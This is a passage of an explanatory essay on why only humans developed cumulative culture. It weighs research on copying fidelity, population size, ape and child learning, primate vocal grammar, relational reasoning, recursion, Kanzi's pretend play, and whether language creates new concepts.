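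This is a good answer to the objection about parents, but it leaves open whether larger populations have had more complex tools. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review by the archaeologist Mark Collard and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of the tests did not support the population hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food was a better predictor of tool complexity than population density was. Collard was one of Vaesen's co-authors, but he has also published evidence for the hypothesis. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more tools and more complex ones.

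Henrich and colleagues say that the negative studies counted the wrong people, because a census gives the size of a tribe, while the model concerns the number of people who share information. Members of a small tribe may learn from many neighbours. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to test, because nobody can tell who learned from whom in the distant past. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) were not persuaded, and in *Reply to Henrich et al* they called the Tasmanian effect a red herring.

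Laboratory studies give the model more support. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, participants are more likely to build on one another's work when their groups are larger or only partly connected, and when they can teach or talk. These experiments show that group size and communication can both matter, but they last a few hours at most and can't establish which limited hominins a million years ago. Even if Vaesen and colleagues are right about population, the case for fidelity stands, because it depends on how well people copy rather than on population size.

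### Apes and children

If communication made the difference, young children should surpass apes in learning from others before they surpass them in much else. The best-known test of this, the study by Herrmann and colleagues described earlier, gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Physical tasks included keeping track of hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. Social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing finger and copying how to open a container. Children and chimpanzees each succeeded in about 68% of trials on the physical tasks, and orangutans in 59%. On the social tasks, children succeeded in about 74% of trials and the apes in 33 to 36%.

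Herrmann and colleagues think that these early social skills help children acquire the rest. The children had no advantage yet in dealing with objects, but they were much better equipped to learn about objects from other people. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the comparison was unfair because every tester was human, so only the children were reading the gestures of their own species. This could account for some of the gap in social tasks, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

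Dean and colleagues (2012) avoided part of this problem by letting animals and children learn from members of their own groups. They gave groups of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. After about 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and four the second. No capuchin reached the third stage after more than 50 hours. The children had only about two and a half hours, but in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the third stage. Children told one another what to do, copied one another's actions and shared their rewards, and those who received more of this help got further. Dean and colleagues saw no comparable teaching or sharing among the capuchins or chimpanzees.

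This is close to a small-scale ratchet, and it links the children's success to communication, but only as a correlation. Children who understood the box more quickly might also have been better at attracting and using help. The children also arrived with several years' experience of human gadgets and of being taught.

Morgan and colleagues (2015) tested how communication affects the learning of a skill. They had 184 adults learn to strike sharp flakes from stone, as Oldowan toolmakers did, and pass on the skill along chains. One group could only examine finished flakes, and another could watch a toolmaker at work. In the other three groups, a teacher could slow down and adjust the learner's grip. The teacher could also gesture in one of these groups, and both gesture and speak in another. The researchers compared the groups on six measures of performance. Watching brought little improvement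 over examining the flakes, teaching helped, and teaching with speech helped most.

Morgan and colleagues suggest that early hominins learned mainly by watching, which may be why Oldowan tools stayed much the same for about 700,000 years. They also suggest that more complex tools may have required teaching or a simple form of language. But modern adults are used to learning through speech and may depend on it more than *Homo habilis* did. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) also found that 25 people with no knowledge of the craft could work out the basic techniques alone when they needed a sharp edge to open a puzzle. Teaching evidently makes the skill easier to learn, but it may not have been necessary for the earliest tools.

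Children can also copy an accumulated design without seeing the actions that produced it, as *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* found. The ratchet depends on the design surviving, and there may be several ways to preserve it. But the finished product reveals less when the skill is complicated. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* argues that the time and effort of learning by low-fidelity methods limit what a culture can hold, because each learner has to reinvent much of what the last one knew. It gives open-heart surgery and building a helicopter as examples of skills that nobody could learn that way.

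### How different are other apes?

Researchers have known for decades that chimpanzees have traditions. Lewis and Laland mentioned 39 that are common in some populations and absent from others for no obvious ecological reason. They doubted that any were cumulative, because a single chimpanzee might have invented even the most complex one. Several recent studies make the contrast with humans less clear.

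Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave a puzzle box that required several steps to 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. None solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the solution from them. So chimpanzees can learn a skill from others even when they have failed to invent it themselves, which is a basic requirement for cumulative culture. This requirement may not be very demanding, since Bridges and colleagues (2024) found that bumblebees could learn a two-step puzzle from trained bees though none had solved it alone.

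Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) looked for cumulative culture in wild chimpanzees by comparing populations' tool use with genetic traces of recent migration between them. The most complex techniques, in which chimpanzees use a set of different tools in sequence, tended to occur in populations that had exchanged migrants, as we would expect if techniques spread between groups and chimpanzees built on them. The researchers conclude that chimpanzees have a few instances of cumulative culture, which stayed rudimentary because their groups had little contact. The evidence is indirect, since nobody watched a technique improve over generations, and related populations might resemble each other for other reasons.

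Weaker kinds of accumulation may require no special mental ability. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that accumulation follows from social transmission itself. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* gives this some support. It notes that homing pigeons' routes become more efficient as experienced birds fly with naive ones, and reproduces the effect in simulated navigators with no sophisticated communication or thought. But a route can't get any shorter once it is straight, while human techniques can go on accumulating new parts. The communication hypothesis has to explain this open-ended growth.

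Ape calls are also richer than researchers once thought. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) recorded about 700 calls and call combinations from wild bonobos and noted more than 300 features of the situation each time, such as whether the caller was feeding or travelling. They used these features to estimate what each call meant and compared the results with the meanings of the combinations. They found four types of combination whose meaning came from their parts. In three of them, one call seemed to modify the other, as "bad" does in "bad dancer", which means someone who dances badly, not necessarily a bad person. In "blond dancer", by contrast, the two meanings are simply added together, since the person is both blond and a dancer.

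Girard-Buttoz and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result for chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, using more than 4,000 recordings from 53 animals. They examined 16 two-call combinations and found that combining calls changed their meaning in several ways. In both studies, researchers inferred meaning from the circumstances in which apes call, which is less direct than testing how listeners respond.

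These findings make it unlikely that humans were the first primates to combine meaningful sounds, though whether apes have anything like recursive grammar is a separate question. They are much weaker evidence that apes can teach by calling. The known combinations are short and concern matters such as feeding, resting and travel, and no study has found an ape using calls to explain a technique to another. On the communication hypothesis, this difference matters most, because a chimpanzee that can announce food but can't explain how to fish for termites still has to rely on others learning the technique by watching closely.

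Chimpanzees therefore seem to have the ingredients of cumulative culture, but to copy too poorly, or live in groups too isolated, to support much of it. That fits a threshold in transmission, since a modest improvement might have been enough to set hominins on a different course. It fits a gradual difference equally well.

Researchers also don't know when hominins began to communicate better. In *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, Bentley and O'Brien (2012) call language the first great tipping point in human culture but admit that its date is poorly documented, because speech leaves no fossils. They see no such tipping point in the roughly one and a half million years when hominins made hand-axes. Besides carrying information, language may have given people concepts they would otherwise have lacked.

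### Why only humans?

The main gap in the communication hypothesis is that it doesn't explain why chimpanzees, dolphins or crows didn't evolve slightly better copying, if a small improvement brings such large rewards. Like many animals, they live in groups, learn from one another and would presumably benefit from keeping what they learn.

One possible answer is that accurate copying is of little use to an animal whose neighbours know nothing worth copying, so it may be a net disadvantage until a stock of knowledge exists. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* reports this start-up problem in a simulation of how brains and social learning evolve together. When social learning was already widespread at the start, large brains and social learning evolved under many conditions once copying fidelity was above 85%. When the animals began by learning mostly alone, which the paper describes as more realistic,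 the required fidelity rose to nearly 100%. The paper adds that its assumptions were deliberately unfavourable to social learning, so these thresholds may be too high.

*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) also finds the conditions restrictive. In its model, accurate copying evolves when individual learning is burdensome and infrequent, and it is more robust when traits are simple and problems easy. These restrictions could explain why social learning is common among animals while cumulative culture is rare. They are also puzzling, because humans most need accurate copying for complicated skills.

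A second answer is that communication takes at least two parties, and their interests may differ. Teaching mainly benefits the learner, while the burden falls mainly on the teacher, and a listener who can't trust the speaker may do better to ignore what it hears. *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* (Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska, 2024) reports the hypothesis that great apes understand other minds about as well as humans do but use this understanding mainly to compete. Some of the evidence is that chimpanzees do better on certain tasks when competing than when they must cooperate or communicate. This might explain why they rarely teach, but not why teaching didn't at least begin within families, since chimpanzees do many other things for their relatives and helping a related learner also helps the teacher's own genes.

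Gunasekaram and colleagues propose that a change in social life came first. In their view, early members of our genus began to move between groups more than chimpanzees do, and came to depend on the techniques that spread with them. That would have enlarged the pool of learners without any new mental ability. It also raises the question of what made it worthwhile for hominins to tolerate strangers whom chimpanzees would often attack.

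## Did abstract thought make the difference?

Another possible answer is that chimpanzees have too little to say to one another to benefit from better communication. Explaining why a snare works, for example, takes concepts such as weight and cause, which an animal can't simply see or smell. Some defenders of the abstraction hypothesis focus on how people think about relations between things, and others on the rules for building complex thoughts out of simple ones.

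### Matching relations

In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disputed Charles Darwin's view that human minds differ from animal minds only in degree. They agreed that animals notice some relations, such as one stick being longer than another. But they argued that only humans think about a relation separately from the objects it connects, and so can recognise it between objects that look completely different. For example, physicists once described the atom as a tiny solar system, with electrons orbiting the nucleus as planets orbit the sun, although the two look nothing alike.

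The usual test of relational reasoning is relational matching-to-sample. The animal sees a sample, say two identical circles, and then chooses between two identical squares and a triangle paired with a star. Neither choice contains a circle, so the animal can't match by shape. It has to notice that the circles are the same as each other and that the squares are too. When the sample is a circle and a cross, the triangle and star are the correct choice.

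A few animals pass. Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997) found that three chimpanzees matched pairs correctly even though the researchers rewarded them whatever they chose. All three had earlier training with arbitrary tokens, and they did as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned an artificial language. Fagot and Thompson (2011) gave baboons a similar test, and 6 of 29 learned it after extensive practice. Smirnova and colleagues (2015) reported that two hooded crows passed with no training on relations, having learned only to match identical items.

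There may be a simpler explanation for these successes. Entropy puts a number on how varied a display is:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is each kind of item's share of the display, and Σ means adding up the results for all the kinds. Two circles have an entropy of 0, because there is only one kind of item and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A triangle and a star have an entropy of 1, because each makes up half of the display. An animal could pass the test without a concept of sameness by choosing the display whose variety is closest to the sample's, much as it might compare two lights by brightness. Penn and colleagues raised this objection, and an earlier experiment supports it. Fagot, Wasserman and Young (2001) trained two baboons to match displays of 16 pictures, then varied the number of pictures and mixed identical pictures with different ones. The baboons' choices suggested that they relied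 on entropy. Two people who took the same tests behaved like the baboons in some ways but not in others.

Using pairs instead of 16 pictures doesn't remove the problem, since the entropy is still 0 for identical pairs and 1 for different ones. Success with other relations is harder to explain away. In Haun and Call (2009), apes and children saw a reward in one cup of a row and had to find another in the corresponding cup of a second row. Chimpanzees, bonobos and children over four showed some mastery even when the cups had no causal connection, but gorillas, orangutans and younger children did not. Penn and colleagues could reply that "the one in the middle" is still a relation an animal can see. That is reasonable, but it makes their hypothesis difficult to test, because an experimenter has to present every relation in a form the animal can perceive.

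### Shapes as programs

Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2022), in *Symbols and mental programs*, propose that humans are unusual in storing what they perceive as short symbolic programs, rather like computer code. Someone could remember a square as four corners in particular places, or as a program for drawing it:

repeat 4 times: draw a line of length 1, then turn 90°

An irregular four-sided figure has no such shortcut, so its program has to specify each length and angle. Programs can also contain other programs. Someone who already has a program for a square can draw a row of three with "repeat 3 times: draw a square, then move right by 2". The "repeat" instruction works for drumbeats as well as lines. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that people have several internal languages of this kind, including ones for music, mathematics and shapes, and that they look for the shortest program that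 reproduces what they perceive.

If they are right, people should find regular shapes easier to handle than irregular ones, and animals without such programs should not. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2021) tested this with 11 four-sided figures, ranging from a square to a shape with no right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. In each trial, five of the six figures shown were the same shape at different sizes and angles, and the sixth had one corner moved by a fixed amount. People found the odd one out much more easily when the shapes were regular. French kindergartners and Himba adults in Namibia with no formal education showed the same effect, so geometry lessons can't explain it.

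Baboons showed no such effect, even after extensive training. A convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition program, made errors much like the baboons'. The network could not reproduce the human pattern, but a model based on exact properties such as right angles and parallel sides could. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues called the effect a possible signature of what makes humans unique.

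Four years later, Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025) reported this sensitivity to geometric regularity in crows. They trained two carrion crows to peck the odd one out among six arbitrary shapes, then tested them on four-sided figures. The crows did better with regular figures from the start, before they could have learned anything about them. Crows probably evolved this sensitivity separately from humans, since the two lineages split more than 300 million years ago and baboons are much more closely related to us.

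The crow result removes the effect's value as a signature. If crows can have it without mathematics, then finding squares easy is either a poor sign of symbolic thought or a sign of a kind of symbolic thought that does not lead to science by itself. The result doesn't refute the idea of mental programs, because the crows' eyes and brains might be tuned to symmetry without anything like a program, and two birds are a small sample.

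### Joining two things into one

The linguists Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick propose that human thought rests on a single operation, which they call Merge. Fujita and Fujita (2021), in *Human language evolution*, define it as an operation that takes two items and forms a set containing both:

Merge(α, β) → {α, β}

The set then counts as an item, so Merge can apply to it again. This makes Merge an example of recursion, which means applying a rule to its own output. Fujita and Fujita illustrate it with the phrase "green tea cup". If we merge "tea" with "cup" and then merge the result with "green", we get

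{green, {tea, cup}}

which means a tea cup that is green. If we start with "green" and "tea" instead, we get

{{green, tea}, cup}

which means a cup for green tea. The words and their order are the same, and only the grouping differs. Three words in a fixed order allow two groupings, four allow five, and ten allow 4,862, though most of them would be nonsense.

Fujita and Fujita take this ambiguity as a reason to doubt that grammar evolved for communication alone. A listener hears the words in a row and has to guess how they are grouped, which can lead to misunderstanding, whereas someone thinking privately already knows which cup they mean. On this view, grammar arose at least partly because it let people combine concepts in their own heads. The argument is only moderately persuasive, because context usually makes the grouping clear, and a speaker who is occasionally misunderstood can still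 convey far more than one without grammar.

A language without much nesting would have been useful too. DeWitt (2013), in *Language evolution and recursive thought*, splits the sentence "Jane said Janice thought June was tired and emotional" into "June was tired. June was emotional. Janice thought it. Jane said." The result is clumsy but more or less understandable. Early speakers could have managed with flat sentences like these and added nesting later.

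Chomsky's theory ties recursion closely to language. Michael Corballis, whose book DeWitt reviews, thinks that recursion came first in other kinds of thought, such as remembering one's past or working out what someone else believes. Some evidence suggests that people's ability to handle recursion is general. In *Cognitive representation of “musical fractals”* (Martins, Gingras and colleagues, 2017), volunteers heard a long, low tone, then a version in which it had gained three shorter, higher ones, then a version in which each of those had gained three more by the same rule. They then had to choose the correct next step. People with little musical training could do this, though musicians did better. Those who did well also tended to do well on recursive tasks with pictures and with planned actions. Scores on a control task, which added tones at only one level, did not show the same link.

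This is better evidence for a broad ability to apply a rule at successive levels than for a special device for grammar. Martins and colleagues also suggest that people may handle more complex hierarchies simply because a larger brain gives them more processing power. Their control task makes that less likely to be the full explanation, but it tested differences among people, and differences between species may have other causes.

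### One mutation or several?

Chomsky has suggested that Merge appeared in one person, whom he calls Prometheus, when that person's brain was "rewired". Prometheus would have been able to form an unlimited number of structured thoughts, even with nobody to talk to, and would have passed the ability on to descendants. Berwick and Chomsky argue that this happened in a single step because Merge is too simple to have evolved in parts. On their view, a mind either can combine things without limit or can't, so there was no partial version of Merge for evolution to build on.

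De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) replied in *Evolutionary dynamics do not motivate a single-mutant theory of human language*. They asked how likely such an event would have been, compared with a series of smaller changes. Any new mutation starts in one individual, and most disappear by chance even if they are useful. If a mutation increases its carriers' average number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s*, its probability of eventually spreading to a whole population is roughly

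1 − e^(−2*s*)

This comes to about 2% for a mutation with a 1% advantage, 18% for a 10% advantage, and 86% for a 100% advantage. So far this favours Prometheus, because a mutation with a huge benefit would probably have spread once it arose.

But a mutation has to arise before it can spread, and mutations with large benefits are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the advantages of useful mutations average 1% and become exponentially rarer as they get bigger. Then only about one useful mutation in 22,000 has an advantage of 10% or more. Such a mutation is nine times as likely to spread as one with an advantage of 1%, which is far too little to make up for its rarity. De Boer and colleagues did a more general version of this calculation, for a population of up to about 15,000. They concluded that the most likely route was a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects.

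This argument is about what was likely beforehand, and unlikely things sometimes happen. If Merge can't be divided, the smaller steps in the calculation were never available, and Merge must have arisen by a lucky accident. The dispute therefore depends on whether something simpler than Merge could have been useful.

Fujita and Fujita think abstract thought made the difference, and they look for its precursors in how people and animals handle objects. The psychologist Patricia Greenfield described three ways a child can nest cups. The child can put one cup inside another, put several cups one after another into the same large cup, or put a small cup into a medium one and then move both together into a large one. The second method corresponds to building "a tea cup that is green", where "tea" and then "green" attach to "cup". The third corresponds to "a cup for green tea", where "green tea"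 has to become a unit before it joins anything else. Apart from a few captive chimpanzees with intensive training, only humans seem to use the third method. Fujita and Fujita suspect that it takes better working memory and the ability to attend to two targets at once, both of which could have improved gradually.

Similar movements of cups and words don't prove that one gave rise to the other. Still, these simpler methods and DeWitt's flat sentences make it easy to imagine useful stages short of Merge, so a single mutation seems unlikely. Fujita and Fujita also estimate that language arose perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 years ago, well after the first tools with handles.

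### Nested calls

In a September 2026 preprint, *Supra-regular recursion in primate vocal sequences*, Remo Nitschke and colleagues claimed that some primate calls are recursive. If they are right, the search for recursion's origin in hominins may be misguided.

The claim depends on a distinction between two classes of grammar. In a regular grammar, what can come next depends only on which of a limited number of states the speaker is in. Such a grammar can produce strings of any length, but it can't keep track of an unlimited number of unfinished phrases, as nested sentences require. "The rat squeaked" can become "The rat the cat chased squeaked" and then "The rat the cat the dog bit chased squeaked". The verbs come in the reverse order of their nouns, so the speaker has to remember each noun and give the most recent one its verb first. This takes a context-free grammar, the simplest kind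 of "supra-regular" grammar, which is more powerful than a regular one.

*Primate Communication May Follow Grammar Patterns Once Thought Uniquely Human* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that Nitschke and colleagues analysed recorded calls from bonobos, common marmosets and olive colobus monkeys. They built models of two classes of grammar, checked both on human recordings, and compared how well they predicted the order of the calls. In all three species, some parts of the sequences looked more like the product of a context-free grammar. The researchers say this challenges the idea that syntax was the decisive step in hominin evolution.

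The researchers measured the order of the calls, not their meaning. They acknowledge that the groupings might be purely formal, like the structure of a tune, and Cockerill notes that the datasets were small and the study had not been peer-reviewed. Also, a regular grammar with enough rules can reproduce any finite set of recordings, so recordings can make a context-free grammar more plausible but can never prove that an animal uses one. *Superregular grammars do not provide additional explanatory power* (Morita and Koda, 2019), an earlier analysis of animal song, found that the more powerful grammars described the songs more compactly but explained nothing extra. *A Comparative Study of Primate Communication Systems* (Nitschke, 2026), the summary of a talk given in April, reported that some of the primate data fitted neither class cleanly and showed "signals of both". This is more cautious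 than the preprint's claim, and probably a better guide until someone repeats the analysis with more data.

There has been a similar argument about orangutans. In *Recursive self-embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans*, Lameira et al. analysed the long calls of wild males and found sounds with one regular beat inside a longer call with a different one. Popular Archaeology's *Wild orangutans show communication complexity thought to be uniquely human* describes later work on the alarm calls of females, which had regular rhythms at three levels. A referee of the first study accepted that its measurements of the rhythms might be correct, but objected that the rhythms were not evidence of recursion unless the word was redefined. The objection seems right to us. A clock that chimes every quarter of an hour and strikes every hour also has one rhythm inside another, but it can't add further levels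 as needed.

Experiments can test recursion more directly than recordings can. Science News' *Monkeys may share a key grammar-related skill with humans* describes how Ferrigno and colleagues (2020) trained three rhesus macaques to touch brackets on a screen in nested order, closing the last-opened pair first. After extra training, two applied the pattern to new brackets. Other researchers contested the result. Cantlon and Piantadosi, who proposed the capacity hypothesis, worked on the study, and the result fits their view that monkeys can learn the pattern but need far more help than people do. An animal with a poor memory for sequences would also find such tasks hard, even if it understood recursion.

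### Imaginary juice

The other recent challenges concern thinking about things that are not present, which an abstract thinker should find easy. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested whether Kanzi could keep track of an imaginary object. He had learned to communicate with symbols and understood a good deal of spoken English.

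Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* describes three experiments. In the first, an experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty transparent cups, pretended to pour one cup back, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He pointed to the right cup 68% of the time, with no reward or correction. The second tested whether he thought the pretend juice was real. He could choose between a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice, and he chose the real juice 77.8% of the time. The third repeated the first with a pretend grape, and he was right 68.9% of the time.

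Guessing would give 50%, so Kanzi was choosing systematically, but he may not have been imagining anything. Juan Carlos Gómez suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026) that Kanzi had learned to point at cups with something in them. Faced with two that looked empty, he might have picked the one that nobody had tipped out, in case it still held something. The choice between real and pretend juice doesn't rule this out, because an ape that reasoned this way would also prefer juice it could see. Povinelli, who co-wrote *Darwin's mistake*, similarly says in Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?* that the study leaves open what kinds of concepts lay behind Kanzi's choices. His objection resembles the one about entropy, since in both cases a correct answer doesn't show that the animal had the right concept.

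Even if Kanzi did imagine the juice, he was following a story that people had made up for him. Paul Harris, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that two-year-olds routinely invent such scenes themselves, for example by drinking from empty cups. Kanzi's upbringing was also exceptional, so we can't infer from him what an ordinary bonobo does. He is better evidence of what a bonobo brain can do with help.

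### Changing one's mind

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford et al., 2025) reports experiments with chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. The chimpanzees got a clue to where food was hidden and made a choice. They then got a clue pointing to a different place and could choose again. Some clues were weak, such as the rattle of food in a shaken box, and others were strong, such as seeing the food directly. The chimpanzees mostly switched when the second clue was stronger and kept their first choice when it was weaker, as they should if they weigh evidence.

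By itself, this doesn't require any thought about evidence. A chimpanzee could simply be more drawn to the place with the better clue. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract on this research, describes a further, more informative experiment with twenty-two chimpanzees. In one version, they chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. They were more likely to switch after seeing the stone. Both objects were inedible, so the chimpanzees were not just reacting to the sight of something they couldn't eat. They seem to have connected the stone with the noise and understood that the noise was no longer a reason to expect food. They also switched more often after discovering that an apple they had seen through blurry glass was a picture.

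This is fairly good evidence that chimpanzees can think about why they expected something, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that other animals respond only to appearances. It is less clear how they do it. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in this study, said in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that they may think mainly in pictures, without anything like the sentence "I hear rattling, so there is probably an apple in the box". Schleihauf suggests that people are special because they give one another reasons and ask for them, which would make communication part of the explanation again.

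### Degree or kind?

The successes of apes, monkeys and crows show that several proposed dividing lines were in the wrong place, but they don't establish Darwin's view that the difference is only one of degree. A score between chance and perfection can come about in several ways. Kanzi could have scored 68% because he always knew where the juice was supposed to be but often lost concentration. He could also have known on 36% of trials and guessed on the other 64%, getting half of those right. Or he may never have imagined any juice, but often chosen the cup that nobody had emptied. In the first two cases he would differ from a child in degree, and in the third he would differ in kind.

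Training adds to the uncertainty. If an animal needs thousands of trials to learn what a child grasps in a few minutes, it may have a weak form of the child's ability, or it may have found a different solution that works only in the laboratory. Researchers can test this by changing the task so that the suspected shortcut stops working, as Schleihauf and colleagues did with the leaf, but few other studies have done this.

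A difference of degree could also have produced a threshold. A chimpanzee that can treat a pair of objects as a unit only after intensive training will rarely build on that unit. A hominin that did it easily could have combined two such units into a larger one, and so on, so a small difference in ability could have had much larger consequences.

Human limits make the comparison even harder. Most people have to read "The rat the cat the dog bit chased squeaked" more than once, and nearly everyone would get lost with another level of embedding. Linguists who believe in unlimited Merge attribute this to memory, since people can work the sentence out with pencil and paper. That explanation is sensible, but if a chimpanzee fails at two levels, memory might be the reason there too.

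## Does language only share thoughts, or does it make new ones possible?

The communication and abstraction hypotheses compete only if language just passes on thoughts people already have. Abstract thought would then have to come first, because nobody can share a concept they lack. But if learning a word can give someone a new concept, language and abstract thought can strengthen each other. People with better concepts have more to say, and children who learn their words start out with better concepts.

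### Reasoning without language

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that language mostly reflects human thought and does not produce it. Part of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Researchers find a volunteer's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person reads or hears sentences with activity while they read or hear something similar but meaningless, such as a list of made-up words. These areas form a network in the left hemisphere that responds to speech, writing and signing. When the volunteer does sums, solves logic problems, reads computer code or works out what someone else believes, this network stays largely inactive and other networks become active.

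Brain scans alone can't settle the question, because an area may be active during a task without being necessary for it. For example, Fedorenko and colleagues mention a study in which pictures of events activated the language network, though less than sentences describing the same events. But people with damage to that network understood the pictures as well as anyone else.

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. Some people with severe aphasia have great difficulty with both words and grammar, yet they can do algebra, reason about causes, find their way around and understand that another person has a false belief. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that no form of thought tested so far requires language. Good language doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have close to typical language but varying degrees of intellectual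 disability.

Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages look designed for talking to others. Common words tend to be short, and related words tend to stand close together, which makes sentences easier to follow. They count ambiguity as evidence too, whereas Fujita and Fujita took the ambiguous "green tea cup" as a sign that grammar arose partly for private thought. Ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows. A language invented to be free of ambiguity proved too complicated for people to learn. This is a good answer to Fujita and Fujita, but it concerns what shaped languages, and languages shaped by communication could still change how their speakers think.

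Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, replies from the Chomskyan side that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. We would expect this if Merge, the operation that joins two items into one, were the source of human thought. The aphasia cases make that claim hard to believe, because the damaged network handles grammar as well as word meanings. Merge might operate elsewhere in the brain and survive the damage, but then it isn't clear why we should call it language.

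### Learning to count

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, defend a more modest claim than Watumull's. They say that a vocabulary contains thousands of abstractions that earlier people discovered and that are much easier to learn than to reinvent, but not that people think in words. A word also compresses what it stands for, so it is easier to remember and combine with others. Their clearest example is number words.

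Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, says that the natural numbers may be our best-studied abstract concepts, though researchers disagree about where they come from. Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) describe two systems that humans are thought to share with other animals. One tracks up to three things exactly, and the other represents larger quantities approximately, so it can easily tell 10 from 20 but not 10 from 11. Neither can represent exactly nine. According to Hyde and colleagues (2011), children can't reliably produce a given number of objects until they learn what the words in the counting sequence mean. But they also get older as they learn, which could explain some of the improvement.

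The Pirahã, an Amazonian people, have no words for exact numbers, and Pirahã adults often make mistakes when matching large sets exactly. The lack of number words might cause these mistakes, or the Pirahã might have little need for exact large numbers in daily life.

*Number without a language model* (Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, 2011) tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua to try to separate the two explanations. They couldn't hear Spanish and had never learned a sign language, so they communicated with their own gestures, called homesign. They had jobs, used money and lived among people who counted all the time. They also did as well as their hearing siblings and friends at imagining rotated objects. The researchers compared the homesigners with four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language.

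In one set of tasks, participants had to produce as many objects or knocks as they had just seen or felt. The homesigners got 93% right for sets of one to three but only 33% for larger sets. The hearing adults got 91% of the larger sets right and the signers 94%. The homesigners' answers were usually close. For example, one held up nine fingers when retelling a story about ten sheep. When the hearing adults had no time to count, they did about as badly as the homesigners.

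The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact size. In another task, an experimenter put some objects in a box and held up the same number of fingers. If she then only stirred the objects, the homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time. If she removed one or doubled the number, they never repeated it, and they nearly always changed it in the right direction. So they seem to have had the idea of an exact number without a reliable way to find out which number it was. Discover, a popular science magazine, reports that the experiments didn't show which part of language was missing, but that Spaepen suspected the counting sequence.

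Fedorenko and colleagues can accept most of this. Fedorenko and Gibson co-wrote an earlier study of the Pirahã that called number a "cognitive technology". They agree that people can compress a picture of nine objects into "nine", but they point out that "9" would do as well and isn't a word in any particular language. Mathematics also doesn't engage the language network. Both sides allow that an inherited symbol can help people think, but they disagree about whether it has to belong to a language.

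That matters much more for theories of the brain than for explaining the human leap. People who count with words, numerals or notches on a stick have usually learned the method from someone else, and it lets them do something they could hardly do before. But someone had to develop the first method without having one, so words can't be the whole origin of abstract thought. The homesigners may show how far an individual can get alone. They used their fingers to keep track of objects they could see, but they didn't think of placing one object beside each object in the set they were trying to match.

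### Growing up without a shared language

If words help build concepts other than numbers, children who learn a language late should be slow to acquire those concepts too. Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language, so these children may have little access to any language for years.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested whether four adult Nicaraguan homesigners understood what other people see and believe. All four could tell what someone across a table was looking at. Each then saw plates with one, two and four cookies, chose the plate with four and discovered that those cookies were fake. None of them predicted that a newcomer who had not seen the cookies before would make the same mistake. They expected the newcomer to choose the two real cookies, as though the newcomer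 also knew that the four were fake. They also failed a similar test with a matchbox that contained a key.

Many people in the comparison groups also failed. Only four of the eight hearing adults with little or no schooling passed the cookie test, and three passed the matchbox test. If each homesigner had the same chance of passing as these adults, all four would fail the cookie test about 6% of the time and the matchbox test about 15% of the time. So the result suggests that language matters but doesn't establish it. The two studies may also have tested the same people, since Coppola worked on both and each tested four homesigners, three of them men. If so, they provide less evidence than two separate studies would.

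Another comparison comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children who came together at a school in Managua around 1980 created a new sign language that later pupils learned from them. Gagne and Coppola describe earlier research in which the later group, tested as adults, used more verbs for mental states and passed more false-belief tests than the first group. The first group had one another to talk to but no older signers to learn from. Lupyan and colleagues would predict this result, since the later pupils inherited a richer vocabulary. But those pupils also inherited a better language for every other purpose, including talking about what people think, so we can't attribute the result to the verbs alone.

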